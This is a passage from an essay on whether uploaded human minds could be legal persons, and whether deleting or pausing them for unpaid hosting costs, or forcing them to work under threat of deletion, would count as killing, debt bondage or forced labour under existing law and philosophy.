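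Similar bills have had mixed results in other states. Tennessee's legislature passed one in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, though The Regulatory Review still called it pending two months later. Oklahoma's House passed its version 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) suggests that it never became law. In Missouri, two Republican senators stalled a bill because they feared losing federal money, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*. The Regulatory Review also counts North Dakota among the states with a ban, but Liebman shows that its legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

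None of these laws could decide whether an upload is a person under the US Constitution or a federal statute. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people, a status that some defend by citing an embryo's potential to become a person. The same argument could apply to a scan of Ruth that nobody has run yet, since running it would take only a computer and $10.

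### Routes to recognition

Ruth would benefit most from being legally recognized as the same person as the original, because she would get back her savings as well as her name. Muzyka argues that the law doesn't regard people with artificial limbs as less human, and he sees no reason to treat an artificial brain differently. On his view, an upload who continues a dying original would take over that person's fortune and debts without inheritance proceedings. Rothblatt similarly thinks "mindclones" would miss the old body much as an amputee misses a limb. But Rothblatt would build a mindclone from someone's recorded thoughts, memories and values, which could produce a good imitation of Ruth rather than Ruth herself.

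Muzyka jokes that anyone who can afford an upload can afford the lawyers to prove that the "talking box" contains a human being. He may be right about the first rich uploads. But a copy made to do accounts at $12 a year has no such lawyers, and her employer has a strong incentive to hire lawyers to argue that she is not a person.

A legislature could create a new legal status for digital people without deciding whether they are the same people as their originals. The status could also cover copies and include protections that existing people don't need, such as requiring hosts to keep a backup or to release the file of someone who wants to move. Utah's legislature has banned itself from recognising AI, but it could still create this status because it can repeal its own law. The disadvantage is that digital people would start as new people with no property unless the statute gives them some.

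A more modest option is partial capacity. Muzyka imagines uploads with some human rights but no personhood. The law would protect them from harmful alteration, and their owners could dispose of them only under conditions set by statute. He compares this to the treatment of livestock, and uploads would still have to work to keep running. Kurki's bundle suggests a better set of rights. An upload who could own her wages, make contracts and sue would be able to save, change hosts and enforce a promise to keep her running, even if she couldn't marry or hold office. Without those powers, a right against cruelty leaves her dependent on the company's goodwill. Muzyka notes that in Roman law a child could complain after birth of harm suffered in the womb. By the same reasoning, an upload might sue after restarting for damage done to her saved state.

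O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, argues that companies are a poor model for digital minds, even though they are already legal persons without bodies. Drawing on law professor Adam Winkler's history of corporate rights, O'Keefe shows that American courts have usually protected companies as associations of people who already had rights. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed a corporation to spend money on political speech because its shareholders had a right to speak. A digital mind has no shareholders from whom it could derive rights. Ruth could not fill that role for her upload, because she is legally dead, and if she were alive, a court would be protecting her and not the copy.

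The argument counts against basing an upload's constitutional rights on those of companies, but it doesn't rule out using a company for practical purposes, such as holding money and paying for the upload's hardware. However, someone else would own the shares and could sell or close the company.

O'Keefe thinks animal protection is the best precedent, which is discouraging. American states have had laws against cruelty to animals since 1821, yet Liebman reports that US courts have consistently refused to treat any animal as a person, including Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Cruelty laws limit how an owner may treat an animal but usually let the owner make it work or have it killed. A similar law for uploads might forbid torturing Ruth but let the company delete her when she stopped earning.

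### What the public would support

Liebman complains that judges who reject animal personhood often tell advocates to ask a legislature, so legal recognition of uploaded people may also depend on voters. Rothblatt expects conscious software to plead for its life, some by trying to be lovable and some by pointing out how hard it works for its masters. Without protective laws, she notes, a creator may save and close the program or delete it.

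Caplan argues that humans would enslave uploads, partly because he expects people to feel little sympathy for them. Surveys about sentient AI give him some support. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults which groups should have legal personhood. About a third would grant it to sentient AI in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included corporations and the environment. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) draws on 3,500 responses to nationally representative surveys in 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI.

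That is well short of a majority, but it is more sympathy than Caplan's view suggests for beings that most respondents thought didn't exist yet. Respondents also had to assume sentience, which a host would dispute. Uploads might do better than other AI while they still have families. Rothblatt imagines a grandmother whose mindclone attends graduations decades after her death, and her grandchildren would presumably object to the mindclone's deletion. People seem less likely to campaign for one of a million copies of an accountant.

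Even majority public support may not be enough to secure legal personhood. In 2024 a Utah State University student told legislators that 60 per cent of Utahns surveyed favoured a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The state's House then voted 58 to 11 for a bill forbidding legal personhood for bodies of water and AI.

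## What may be done to a digital person who cannot pay?

If a court recognised Ruth's upload as a person, it might next have to decide whether her host could switch her off for not paying the bill. Hanson (1999) raised the problem in *Re: Uploaded memories*, a December post to an email list. Another member, Kathryn Riley, had asked whether computers would have room for everything uploads wanted to remember. Hanson replied that storage would have a price, so uploads who weren't very rich would sometimes have to do without it. He then described a more extreme case, in which a lender pays to create an upload who runs on rented hardware. If she can't repay the loan, she loses the hardware, which Hanson called eviction.

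Riley objected that eviction seemed to violate a person's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Hanson (1999), in *Re: Human rights?*, replied that a society could forbid eviction, but lenders would then make fewer loans and fewer uploads would exist. He thought this might hurt the society's growth, "though perhaps not hurt it a lot". He also asked Riley whether it was better to create a life and then have to end it, or never to create it.

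### The price of forbidding eviction

Hanson is right that a ban would cost lenders money, but the amount depends on what the law forbids. Suppose a lender pays for 100 copies of an accountant, at an invented price of $10 a year each, and ten of them never find work. If the law made the lender run those ten at human speed forever, the lender would need $200 for each at 5 per cent interest, or $2,000 in total. To recover that, it would have to charge the 90 working copies about $22 each. Copies who earn $12 a year and keep only a few cents could hardly pay that, so most would never exist.

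If the law instead let the lender slow the ten down to a hundredth of human speed, each would cost 10 cents a year, and the charge to each working copy would fall to about 22 cents. If the lender only had to keep their files, and storing each one's files cost a cent a year, the charge would be about 2 cents. Some copies with very thin margins might still not get made. But Hanson's reply is much stronger against a law that guarantees full speed than against one that forbids deletion. His question to Riley also leaves out the option of creating the life and pausing it when the money runs out.

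### Does a short life excuse its ending?

A ban on eviction might prevent some lives that would have been worth living. Suppose a lender will create a copy only on terms that allow eviction, and the copy has one good year before her money runs out. It is hard to say that the lender harmed her by creating her on those terms, since otherwise she would not have existed.

This is a case of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some choices that seem to wrong a person also determine whether that person exists. In one of Parfit's examples, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, which gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. As long as the first child's life is worth living, that child can't claim that he would have been better off if she had waited.

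The problem arises for the decision to create the copy, but not for the decision to evict her, because by then she exists and will be worse off if her host switches her off. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about whole populations of digital minds. People disagree about whether we owe anything to those who might never exist, but that disagreement stops mattering once those minds exist. So one can agree with Hanson that a brief life is better than none and still think that ending it wrongs the person who is living it.

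A host might answer that the copy's existence was a package deal, and that she should be grateful for the year she had. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* calls this the objection from existential debt. In its example, a robot with a human-level mind costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner calls it an ingrate that owes him its life. People sometimes defend eating humanely raised beef in the same way, arguing that the rancher bred the steer only to kill it and would not have bred it otherwise.

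The paper compares the robot to the child of a couple, Ana and Vijay. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep supporting him, and since no one else can easily take him in, they kill him painlessly. They could point out that he has had eight happy years, and that they wouldn't have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this defence. The boy may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but that doesn't give them the right to kill him.

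The comparison with parents works better against a lender who pays to create a copy than against a host who only rents her a machine. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that anyone who creates a human-level AI, or buys and launches one, must support it or at least give it "a fair shot" at a satisfactory life. A lender who creates an accountant knowing that her wage will barely cover her running cost has arguably not done so. A host whose tenant arrived with her own money has taken on less responsibility. The paper also concedes that the comparison weakens if the AI has mature judgement from the start, as a copied accountant would.

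How much a copy loses when she is evicted depends partly on how long she has been running. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that some uploads would think eviction not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made. That is plausible for an hour-old copy whose original is still running, but a copy who has lived apart for ten years could lose a marriage that her original knows nothing about.

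The years she would lose also count. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds who are psychologically mature but chronologically young, and who could live very long lives if someone paid for them. They think such minds could have an especially strong claim to life-extending resources if dying young is a great loss, or is unfair when others live to be old. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the host should be the one to pay.

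### Killing, letting die and the ownership of hardware

A host might argue that eviction isn't killing because it only stops supplying something. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 paper *A Defense of Abortion* contains the best-known argument of this kind. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist whose kidneys have failed. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your kidneys can save him, and he needs them for nine months. Thomson thinks you may unplug yourself even though he will die, because a right to life doesn't include a right to use another person's body.

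A host could say the same about its processors, but people usually have a much stronger claim to their kidneys than to their equipment. The host also chose to take Ruth as a customer, whereas you never agreed to support the violinist. Thomson adds that if he survives the unplugging, you have no right to kill him. Digital people do survive being unplugged, as long as the saved state exists. Her argument may justify stopping the machine, but not deleting the file, at least if someone else is willing to store it.

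In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan looks for the criteria that separate killing from letting die when someone removes life support. Ownership is central to his answer, which Persson and Savulescu (2005) explain in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. Someone who withdraws aid lets the recipient die if she was providing it and it was still drawing on her own resources. A stranger who withdraws the same aid without the provider's permission kills the recipient. On this view, a host that switches off its own machine lets Ruth die, while a competitor who cuts the cable kills her. If Ruth owned the machine, a creditor who broke in and switched it off would kill her too.

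McMahan accepts an odd consequence of his view. If a man takes fish he has bred from his aquarium, he lets them die, whereas someone who takes fish from the sea kills them. Persson and Savulescu imagine that one sea fish has slipped into the aquarium. McMahan would have to say that when the owner empties it, the owner kills that fish but lets the others die. This is uncomfortably close to the case of a host that switches off a rack of minds, some of whom it created and one of whom moved in from elsewhere.

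Persson and Savulescu mainly object that McMahan builds a moral judgement into his definition of letting die. He counts a withdrawal as letting die because the resources belong to the person withdrawing them, so he can't then argue that the withdrawal is permissible because it is letting die. They propose that you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. On this view, switching off a machine that would otherwise have kept running causes a death, whoever owns the machine, while failing to renew a prepaid account only lets one happen. They draw the same contrast for Tony Bland, an English patient in a persistent vegetative state. Removing his feeding tube caused his death, but not replacing an empty bag of food would have let him die.

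If they are right, a host could change from causing deaths to allowing them by billing in advance, which makes it hard to believe that the difference matters much. James Rachels's pair of cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, supports the same conclusion. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones only lets his cousin die, but he hardly seems better than Smith. McMahan and his critics also agree that a mother who starves her baby lets it die, and that she acts wrongly because she has a duty to feed it. The host's duties to Ruth matter more than whether it causes her death or allows it.

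Criminal lawyers can't so easily ignore whether something is called an act or an omission. *Medical "Omissions"*, a section of an American legal text, considers a doctor who turns off the respirator of a patient in an irreversible coma. If this is an act, it is murder, because the doctor has knowingly caused a death. If it is an omission, she is guilty only if she had a duty to continue. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, defends the standard view, that she allows the patient to die, against some common criticisms. Hosts would no doubt like to rely on that view, but doctors usually apply it to patients who are dying of an illness, whereas Ruth isn't ill and running her works perfectly well.

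### A right to life that depends on a machine

Courts have already heard from people who needed a machine to stay alive and couldn't afford one. In *Soobramoney v Minister of Health (KwaZulu-Natal)* (1997), Thiagraj Soobramoney, an unemployed 41-year-old with chronic kidney failure, asked South Africa's Constitutional Court for dialysis at a state hospital in Durban. He had paid a private clinic about 1,000 rand a session, two or three times a week, until his money ran out and he owed the clinic about 25,000 rand. The state hospital's 20 machines were serving 85 patients, when ideally they would have served 60. The hospital gave priority to patients whose kidneys could recover, and accepted chronic patients only if they could have a transplant, which Soobramoney's heart disease ruled out.

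South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to life and forbids refusing anyone emergency medical treatment. Soobramoney relied on both provisions to seek dialysis and lost. The judges held that chronic kidney failure was not an emergency. They also declined to derive a right to dialysis from the right to life, because the constitution deals with health care separately and requires the state to provide it only within its available resources. Dialysis for one chronic patient cost about 60,000 rand a year, and if the hospital treated Soobramoney, it would have to treat everyone in his position.

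Ruth could expect the same answer if she argued that her right to life entitled her to a machine at public expense. One of the judges, Albie Sachs, wrote that the right to life could not include a right "indefinitely to evade death". His reasoning counts more against Ruth than against Soobramoney, because she could claim her $10 for centuries.

But the judgment depends heavily on scarcity. The court distinguished an Indian case in which several hospitals had turned away a man with head injuries, though more than one could have taken him. A host that evicts Ruth and leaves her machine idle resembles those hospitals, while a host that needs the machine to keep somebody else alive is more like the hospital in Durban. Even then, the Durban doctors chose patients by medical guidelines that nobody had called unreasonable, whereas a host would choose by who had paid. A host can also keep Ruth alive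 at a hundredth of the usual speed, but the doctors couldn't keep Soobramoney alive on a hundredth of the usual dialysis.

The host's closest counterpart in the case is the private clinic. The clinic was not a party, so the judges never decided whether it could turn away a patient who owed it money. They did describe an emergency as a sudden catastrophe that leaves no time to make other arrangements. If Ruth's host went bankrupt overnight, that might qualify. A court could then order someone to keep her running, or at least to keep her file, until she found another host.

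Scott and Alston argue in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context* that the case's reasoning would cause problems if courts repeated it. Medical Brief describes a later appeal by an asylum seeker whose hospital had decided to stop dialysis, which raised the question of whether a hospital may withdraw treatment because of a patient's legal status. An upload whom the law classed as property would face that question in a more extreme form.

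### Slower, paused or deleted

Suppose Ruth loses her job with $2 in savings. At human speed, that pays for 73 days. At a hundredth of human speed, it lasts 20 years, but she still experiences only 73 days, because a year of experience costs $10 at every speed.

Slowing down does buy her more experience if she can live on the interest. The speed she can afford indefinitely is:

speed = savings × interest rate ÷ yearly running cost at human speed

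Her $2 earns 10 cents a year at 5 per cent interest. Running at human speed costs $10 a year, so the interest pays for a hundredth of that speed, and she experiences about three and a half days in each calendar year. After 20 years she has had the same 73 days she could have bought at the start, and she still has the $2. The table compares her choices, assuming storage is free and the interest rate is after inflation.

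| What happens to Ruth | Her experience over 20 years | Her savings after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at human speed until the money is gone | 73 days | nothing |
| Runs at a hundredth of human speed on the interest | 73 days | $2 |
| Pauses and leaves the money invested | none | $5.31 |
| Her host deletes her | none, then or later | no use to her |

Pausing works surprisingly well for Ruth, whose $2 would grow to $200 in about 94 years. The interest on that would then pay to run her at human speed indefinitely. But if she had owed $2 when her host paused her, she would owe $200 by then, so pausing is a humane response to arrears only if the law also stops the interest on the debt. She would also have to trust someone to look after her money and restart her on time, because she couldn't check on them while paused.

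These figures are sensitive to the assumed storage cost and interest rate. If storage cost a cent a year, Ruth's interest would pay for a little less than a hundredth of human speed. At 10 cents a year, storage would use up the interest and leave her paused. At the 1 per cent interest assumed earlier, $2 would buy only a five-hundredth of human speed, or about 17 hours of experience a year.

In his blog post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson suggests that poor ems could run slower while remaining free. Nobody would own Ruth, but at a hundredth of human speed she would lose most of the life she had. A ten-year-old daughter would be twenty after five weeks of Ruth's experience. A minute's conversation would take an hour and forty minutes, so few humans would have the patience to talk to her. She would have trouble finding work, since an employer would have to wait 100 days for a day's accounts,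 and her knowledge of tax law would be out of date by the time she finished them.

Slow running also exposes her to more danger for each year she experiences. If there is a 1 per cent chance every calendar year that someone loses her file, she can expect it to last about a century. At a hundredth of human speed, she would experience one year in that time, which is still better than 73 days. Pausing carries the same risk but gives her no experience, and a file stored for a century would have a 63 per cent chance of being lost.

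Ruth might reasonably prefer any of these options except deletion, so the choice between slowing and pausing should probably be hers. Her host would gain little from deleting her, since that would save only the price of storage and she could never repay her debt. Deletion is mainly useful to the host as a threat, which might get Ruth to work on terms she would otherwise refuse.

### What the law already does for debtors

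American bankruptcy law lets people keep some of their property, such as part of the value of a home and the tools of their trade, and cancels many of their remaining debts. For a digital person, the most important exemption would be the saved state itself, since a creditor who could seize it could hold her hostage. The next most important would be a small amount of money. At 5 per cent interest, exempting $2 would let Ruth keep running at a hundredth of human speed, and $200 would let her run at full speed. Hanson's reply to Riley applies here too, because lenders who can't take the $200 will lend less.

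Exemptions don't help a debtor who owns nothing. Rules on cutting off utilities go further, because they can require a company to keep supplying a customer who hasn't paid. In American bankruptcy cases, a utility may not disconnect a debtor merely because of old unpaid bills, but it may do so if she gives no assurance within 20 days that she will pay new ones. A similar rule would give Ruth time to find another host, but if her current host slowed her to a hundredth of human speed, the 20 days would feel to her like less than five hours.

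English water law is more generous. Since 1999, water companies in England and Wales have not been allowed to disconnect homes for unpaid bills, or to cut the flow to a trickle to force payment. The French electricity company EDF announced in November 2021 that from the following April it would stop disconnecting most households in arrears and would instead limit their power, leaving enough for lights and a refrigerator. Slow running is closer to EDF's policy, while the English rule would require hosts to keep people running at full speed whether or not they paid.

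Suppose ten of a host's 100 customers can't pay. Running those ten at full speed would add about $1.11 to each other customer's $10 annual bill, which many people on subsistence wages couldn't afford. Running them at a hundredth of human speed would add about a cent. The law would have to bind every host, or customers would move to hosts that didn't charge the extra cent. But if running costs are anything like proportional to speed, a legal minimum speed would cost so little that deletion for debt would be very hard to justify. Ruth would still need a job, or someone else's money, to get back to human speed.

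## Is work done to avoid deletion forced labour?

Suppose Ruth's host tells her it will delete her unless she prepares tax returns, and she prepares them. The host could say that most humans are in the same position, since they have to work to eat. A baker who hates baking but does it because he needs the money isn't doing forced labour, although he would go hungry if he stopped.

A commenter on Hanson's blog rejected this comparison, arguing that a person whom someone else will kill for not working is a slave, and that the same should hold for software. Nature kills a lazy man who starves, but a hardware owner who deletes an idle em kills it himself. The commenter allowed that hunger might be a fair comparison if programs somehow had to work directly for their power or memory.

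Both comparisons leave something out. Before he starves, the baker can try another bakery, borrow from his sister or live for a while on what is in the cupboard, and in many countries the state will pay him something. Ruth can't look for another host while she is paused, and she can't move unless her present host sends the file. The baker can also go hungry without anybody doing anything to him, whereas somebody has to give the command that erases Ruth.

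The commenter, however, blames human hunger too much on nature. A man who starves in a city full of bread does so partly because other people own the bread and the police will stop him taking it. If a job he takes in order to eat can still be free, then Ruth's isn't unfree merely because people decide whether she gets electricity. A host that stops the machine when the money runs out, but keeps the file, does roughly what a shop does when it won't give bread away. The commenter has a stronger argument about deletion, which goes much further than refusing to supply electricity.

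It helps to ask whether the host would accept someone else's money instead of Ruth's work. Suppose her aunt offers to pay the $10 it costs to run her for a year. If the host takes the money and stops requiring Ruth to work, it only wanted to be paid for running her. If it refuses and insists on the tax returns, it is using the threat of deletion to get work out of her.

### Who owns the machine?

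The answer may also depend on who owns the hardware. Suppose Ruth has no savings and earns $12 a year, and a court has accepted that she is a person. She might be in any of three situations.

In the first case, Ruth's employer is also her host. It will delete her if she stops working, and it won't send her file to anyone else. In the second, an accounting firm employs her and a separate data centre runs her for $10 a year. The firm can sack her but can't switch her off. The data centre will delete her if she doesn't pay, but it sets no conditions on how she earns the money. In the third, she works for the accounting firm but owns her machine, and pays only for power and repairs, say $4 a year. If she can't pay the electricity bill, the machine stops, but her file stays on her own disk.

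### Forced labour and debt bondage in international law

The International Labour Organisation's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which that person has not volunteered. It exempts military service, civic duties, emergency work and convict labour under public supervision, none of which would normally apply to a private host. States that ratify it must make forced labour a crime.

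The organisation's committee of experts discussed people like the baker in a 2007 survey, *Eradication of Forced Labour*. The committee thought that an employer or state isn't accountable for every pressure that makes people take jobs, and that the need to earn a living matters only when combined with something for which the employer or state is accountable.

An employer that is also the host is clearly responsible for much of what happens to Ruth. It might reply that deletion isn't a penalty, only the end of a service that Ruth no longer pays for. That reply fails if the employer turned down her aunt's $10. It is weak even if her aunt never offered, because a firm that only wants to stop supplying Ruth can stop the machine without deleting her file. Refusing to release the file may be a penalty too. *Forced labour*, an entry on a business ethics website, interprets "penalty" broadly enough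 to include keeping a worker's identity papers, and Ruth's only saved state matters more to her than a passport would.

If the host is separate from the employer, this probably isn't forced labour, because the accounting firm that gets the work threatens only dismissal, and the data centre that threatens deletion doesn't ask for work. But the convention doesn't require the threat to come from whoever receives the work, so the two companies might still be liable if they agreed that the data centre would delete anyone the firm dismissed. The state might also be responsible if it passed a law like the Ohio bill, which would stop AI systems from owning property, because Ruth could then never save enough to turn down a job.

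If Ruth owns the machine she runs on, she has to pay for its electricity, but nobody is threatening her. Her work therefore isn't forced labour under the convention, however badly she needs it.

The United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery*, adopted in 1956, covers debt bondage. This arises when a debtor pledges his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security for a debt, and either the reasonable value of the work doesn't go towards paying off the debt or the length and nature of the work aren't limited and defined. A worker can therefore be in bondage for somebody else's debt, but the definition doesn't cover her if nobody has pledged her work as security, however desperate she is.

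Suppose Ruth owes her host $20 for the scan and has pledged her work as security. If the host takes $10 of her $12 yearly wage for running her and puts the other $2 towards the debt, she will pay it off in ten years, and the arrangement is probably not debt bondage. If the host also charges 10 per cent interest, the $2 will only cover the interest, and she will owe $20 forever. If the host instead charges her $12 for running that costs $10 elsewhere, nothing will go towards the debt. These last two arrangements look like debt bondage.

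Owning the hardware wouldn't protect her from this, since she might have bought the machine from her employer on credit and pledged her work to cover the price. A separate data centre could also have her pledge work to cover unpaid bills. The test depends on the terms of the debt, so any of the three arrangements could meet it or fail it.

The 1956 convention also covers serfdom, which fits the first arrangement well. A serf is a tenant who must live and work on another person's land, whether paid or not, and is not free to change that status. Similarly, an upload whose employer won't release her file must live and work on the employer's server. A court would have to stretch the word "land" to cover a server.

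### Peonage and the right to quit

In December 1907 a farm hand, Alonzo Bailey, agreed to work for an Alabama company for a year and took $15 in advance. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alonzo Bailey v. State of Alabama* (1911) records, the contract set his wage at $12 a month, but the company would pay him $10.75 and keep the rest, recovering the advance in exactly a year. He left in early February. Under Alabama law, leaving without repaying the money was evidence that he had meant to defraud the company, and he wasn't allowed to testify about intentions he had kept to himself. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $30. If he didn't pay the fine and costs, he would do 136 days of hard labour.

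In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law under the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The official summary of the decision defines a peon as someone "compelled to work for his creditor until his debt is paid". It made no difference that Bailey had agreed to the work. If a debtor quits, the creditor may sue for the resulting loss but may not force the debtor to keep working.

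If Ruth owes her employer money and it will delete her for quitting, she comes close to the definition of a peon. The Thirteenth Amendment binds private individuals as well as governments, and the justices in Bailey's case described it as prohibiting all coercion of one person to work for another's benefit. That description could cover an employer's threat of deletion, even though Alabama used criminal law against Bailey.

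Peonage is harder to find when the host and the employer are separate companies. Three years after Bailey's case, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the U.S. Supreme Court called peonage compulsory service "based upon the indebtedness of the peon to the master". Ruth's creditor would be the data centre, but she works for the accounting firm. The firm could become her creditor by paying her overdue bill and having her work it off. Similarly, in *Reynolds*, a private surety paid a convict's fine and the convict worked to repay him. That system was unlawful because quitting was a crime. If Ruth could leave the firm and merely owe it money, she would have no complaint under *Bailey*.

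For a digital person, though, debt alone can be fatal. Bailey could have lost a lawsuit over the $15 and gone on living. If a creditor wins a judgment against Ruth and takes her machine or the money that pays for her electricity, she stops running. The right to quit is worth much less to her unless the law protects both from creditors.

### From physical force to "serious harm"

*United States v. Kozminski*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1988, concerned two men with intellectual disabilities who worked on a Michigan dairy farm. They worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The farmers and their employees abused them, brought them back when they left, and once threatened to send one of them to an institution. Prosecutors argued that the men had become "psychological hostages" who believed they had no alternative.

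The government wanted the justices to treat work as involuntary servitude if the victim saw no tolerable alternative to it. Ruth's work would meet that test under all three arrangements. The majority rejected the test, partly because it could make a criminal of a parent who got an adult son to work in the family business by threatening to withdraw affection. They held that a criminal conviction requires the use or threat of physical restraint, physical injury or coercion through the law. They ordered a new trial for the farmers because there was enough evidence of that kind to convict them.

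Even this narrow test probably covers an employer that is also the host. The justices discussed the "padrones", who took boys from Italy in the nineteenth century and made them work as street musicians and beggars in American cities. The children were stranded without family, money or help, and had to work for their masters or risk physical harm. The majority described them as physically unable to leave. An upload whose only file is on her employer's server is at least as stranded. A court is less certain to call deletion a physical injury, but a judge who had already accepted Ruth as a person would find it awkward to deny that destroying her injured her physically.

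The other two arrangements fall outside the test. The justices agreed with an earlier judge, Henry Friendly, that criminal law shouldn't apply where an employee still has a choice, "however painful". Ruth can leave the accounting firm and look for other work until her money runs out. Her employer isn't restraining her, and the data centre isn't making her work.

The majority invited Congress to change the law if it disagreed, and Congress created an offence of forced labour in 2000, which it amended in 2008. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1589 Forced Labor* (2023) covers anyone who knowingly obtains work by means of "serious harm or threats of serious harm". It also covers schemes intended to make workers believe they will suffer such harm if they stop, so it can apply even if a host never makes an explicit threat.

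Under the definition, which GovInfo publishes in full, serious harm can be physical or nonphysical, including psychological, financial and reputational harm. The harm must be enough to make a reasonable person of the same background and in the same circumstances keep working. The *Kozminski* majority had worried that a broad test would leave people unable to tell what was illegal. But the U.S. Department of Justice said in a brief that no court has found this definition unconstitutionally vague.

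An employer that will delete Ruth for refusing to work is threatening serious harm on any sensible reading. The separate accounting firm is a harder case, because it knows that sacking her may lead to her deletion and that she works partly because she fears this. But sacking someone for poor work is normally legitimate, and in *United States v. Bradley* (2004), a federal appeals court distinguished improper threats from warnings of bad but legitimate consequences.

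The firm can't rely on that if it starts using the data centre as a threat. LexPlug's *United States v. Calimlim Case Brief* describes employers who committed forced labour by exploiting a worker's immigration status and threatening her with deportation, although only the government could deport her. By the same reasoning, a firm that threatened to report Ruth to her host as unable to pay unless she worked double shifts might be guilty, even though another company would delete her. If she owned her machine, someone would have to threaten that machine, its power supply or something else she badly needed.

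### When hunger counts as force

Indian law goes furthest towards treating poverty itself as compulsion. In *People's Union for Democratic Rights v. Union of India* (1982), the Supreme Court of India heard a complaint about the treatment of workers building venues for the Asian Games in Delhi. Middlemen took a rupee a day from each worker's pay, leaving the workers with less than the minimum wage of 9.25 rupees. Article 23 of India's constitution bans forced labour, including by private employers.

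Justice P. N. Bhagwati, who wrote the judgment, held that force can be physical or legal, but can also be "compulsion arising from hunger and poverty, want and destitution", or anything else that leaves a person with no alternative. He thought economic circumstances often put more pressure on people than physical force or legislation. This reasoning applies to Ruth under all three arrangements, because she would stop running without the wage, whoever owned the machine.

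The ruling is much narrower than the reasoning. Bhagwati held that people who receive the minimum wage are not doing forced labour, because they get what the law entitles them to. If a legislature set a minimum wage of $15 a year for uploads, Ruth's $12 job would be forced labour. If it set the minimum at $11, the job would be lawful, although neither her pay nor her fear of deletion had changed. If uploads had no minimum wage, the ruling would provide no figure to compare her pay with.

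A starving man who accepts the minimum wage has no more choice than one who accepts a rupee less. Bhagwati presumably had to set a limit, or much of the work done in India would have been unconstitutional. A court can also order minimum pay, as he did. The Wire's *Four Decades of Constitutional Vigilance* calls the judgment the foundation of modern Indian law on forced labour. Its rule is a good one against underpayment, but we can't use it to determine whether someone on the minimum wage works voluntarily.

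### Rights and acceptable alternatives

Hosts would welcome Robert Nozick's answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thinks a choice can be voluntary even if the person has only one tolerable option. It is voluntary if nature removed the other options, or if other people removed them while acting within their rights.

Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable everyone is, from A down to Z. The As marry each other, then the Bs, and so on. By the end, each Z can marry the other or stay single. Both might have preferred someone else, but nobody wronged them by marrying another person, so Nozick says they marry voluntarily. He says the same of a worker who must choose between an unpleasant job and starvation, if everyone else has acted within their rights.

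Under Nozick's definition, whether Ruth's work is voluntary depends on whether the host has a right to delete her. A host may well be entitled to stop its machine but not to erase her file. In that case, her work is voluntary if refusing it means being switched off with her file intact, but involuntary if refusing it means deletion. The host also can't justify the threat by pointing out that Ruth chose to work, because calling her choice voluntary already assumes that the host was entitled to make the threat.

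G. A. Cohen objects in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) that Nozick's definition absurdly implies that a justly imprisoned murderer isn't forced to be in prison, since locking him up violates none of his rights. Cohen is surely right that the murderer is forced to be there. Someone can force you to do something even when they are entitled to, so a host with every right to delete Ruth could still be forcing her to work.

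Cohen doesn't conclude that every poor worker is forced to work for an employer, since some manage to set up small businesses. He compares workers to ten people in a locked room with one heavy key, which will let out only the first person to use it. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but they are not free to leave together. Digital workers might be worse off. Even at 5 per cent interest, an accountant who saves 10 cents a year would need about 95 years before the interest covered her $10 annual running cost, so she has little chance of escaping the need to work even if no other worker tries.

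In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman argues that whether a job offer is coercive depends partly on who is responsible for the worker's lack of alternatives. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, takes him to an island, and the next day offers him a job there at a miserable wage. The man needs the job and takes it. Another factory owner on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, also offers him poorly paid work. Zimmerman thinks that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, although the other owner may be exploiting the man. In his view, an offer is coercive if the person making it is actively keeping the worker from a feasible starting position that the worker would much prefer.

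A host that employs Ruth and refuses to release her file is like the kidnapper, and the separate accounting firm is like the other owner. The comparison works only if she has somewhere better to go. If every other host charges $10 and every other employer pays $12, moving would gain her little, and the job offer would not be coercive under Zimmerman's test. But it is odd to call it an offer, since a robber who demands your money or your life could also say that he is offering to spare you in exchange for your wallet. If Ruth has a right not to be deleted, her host is making a threat, and she can object to it without a theory of coercive offers.

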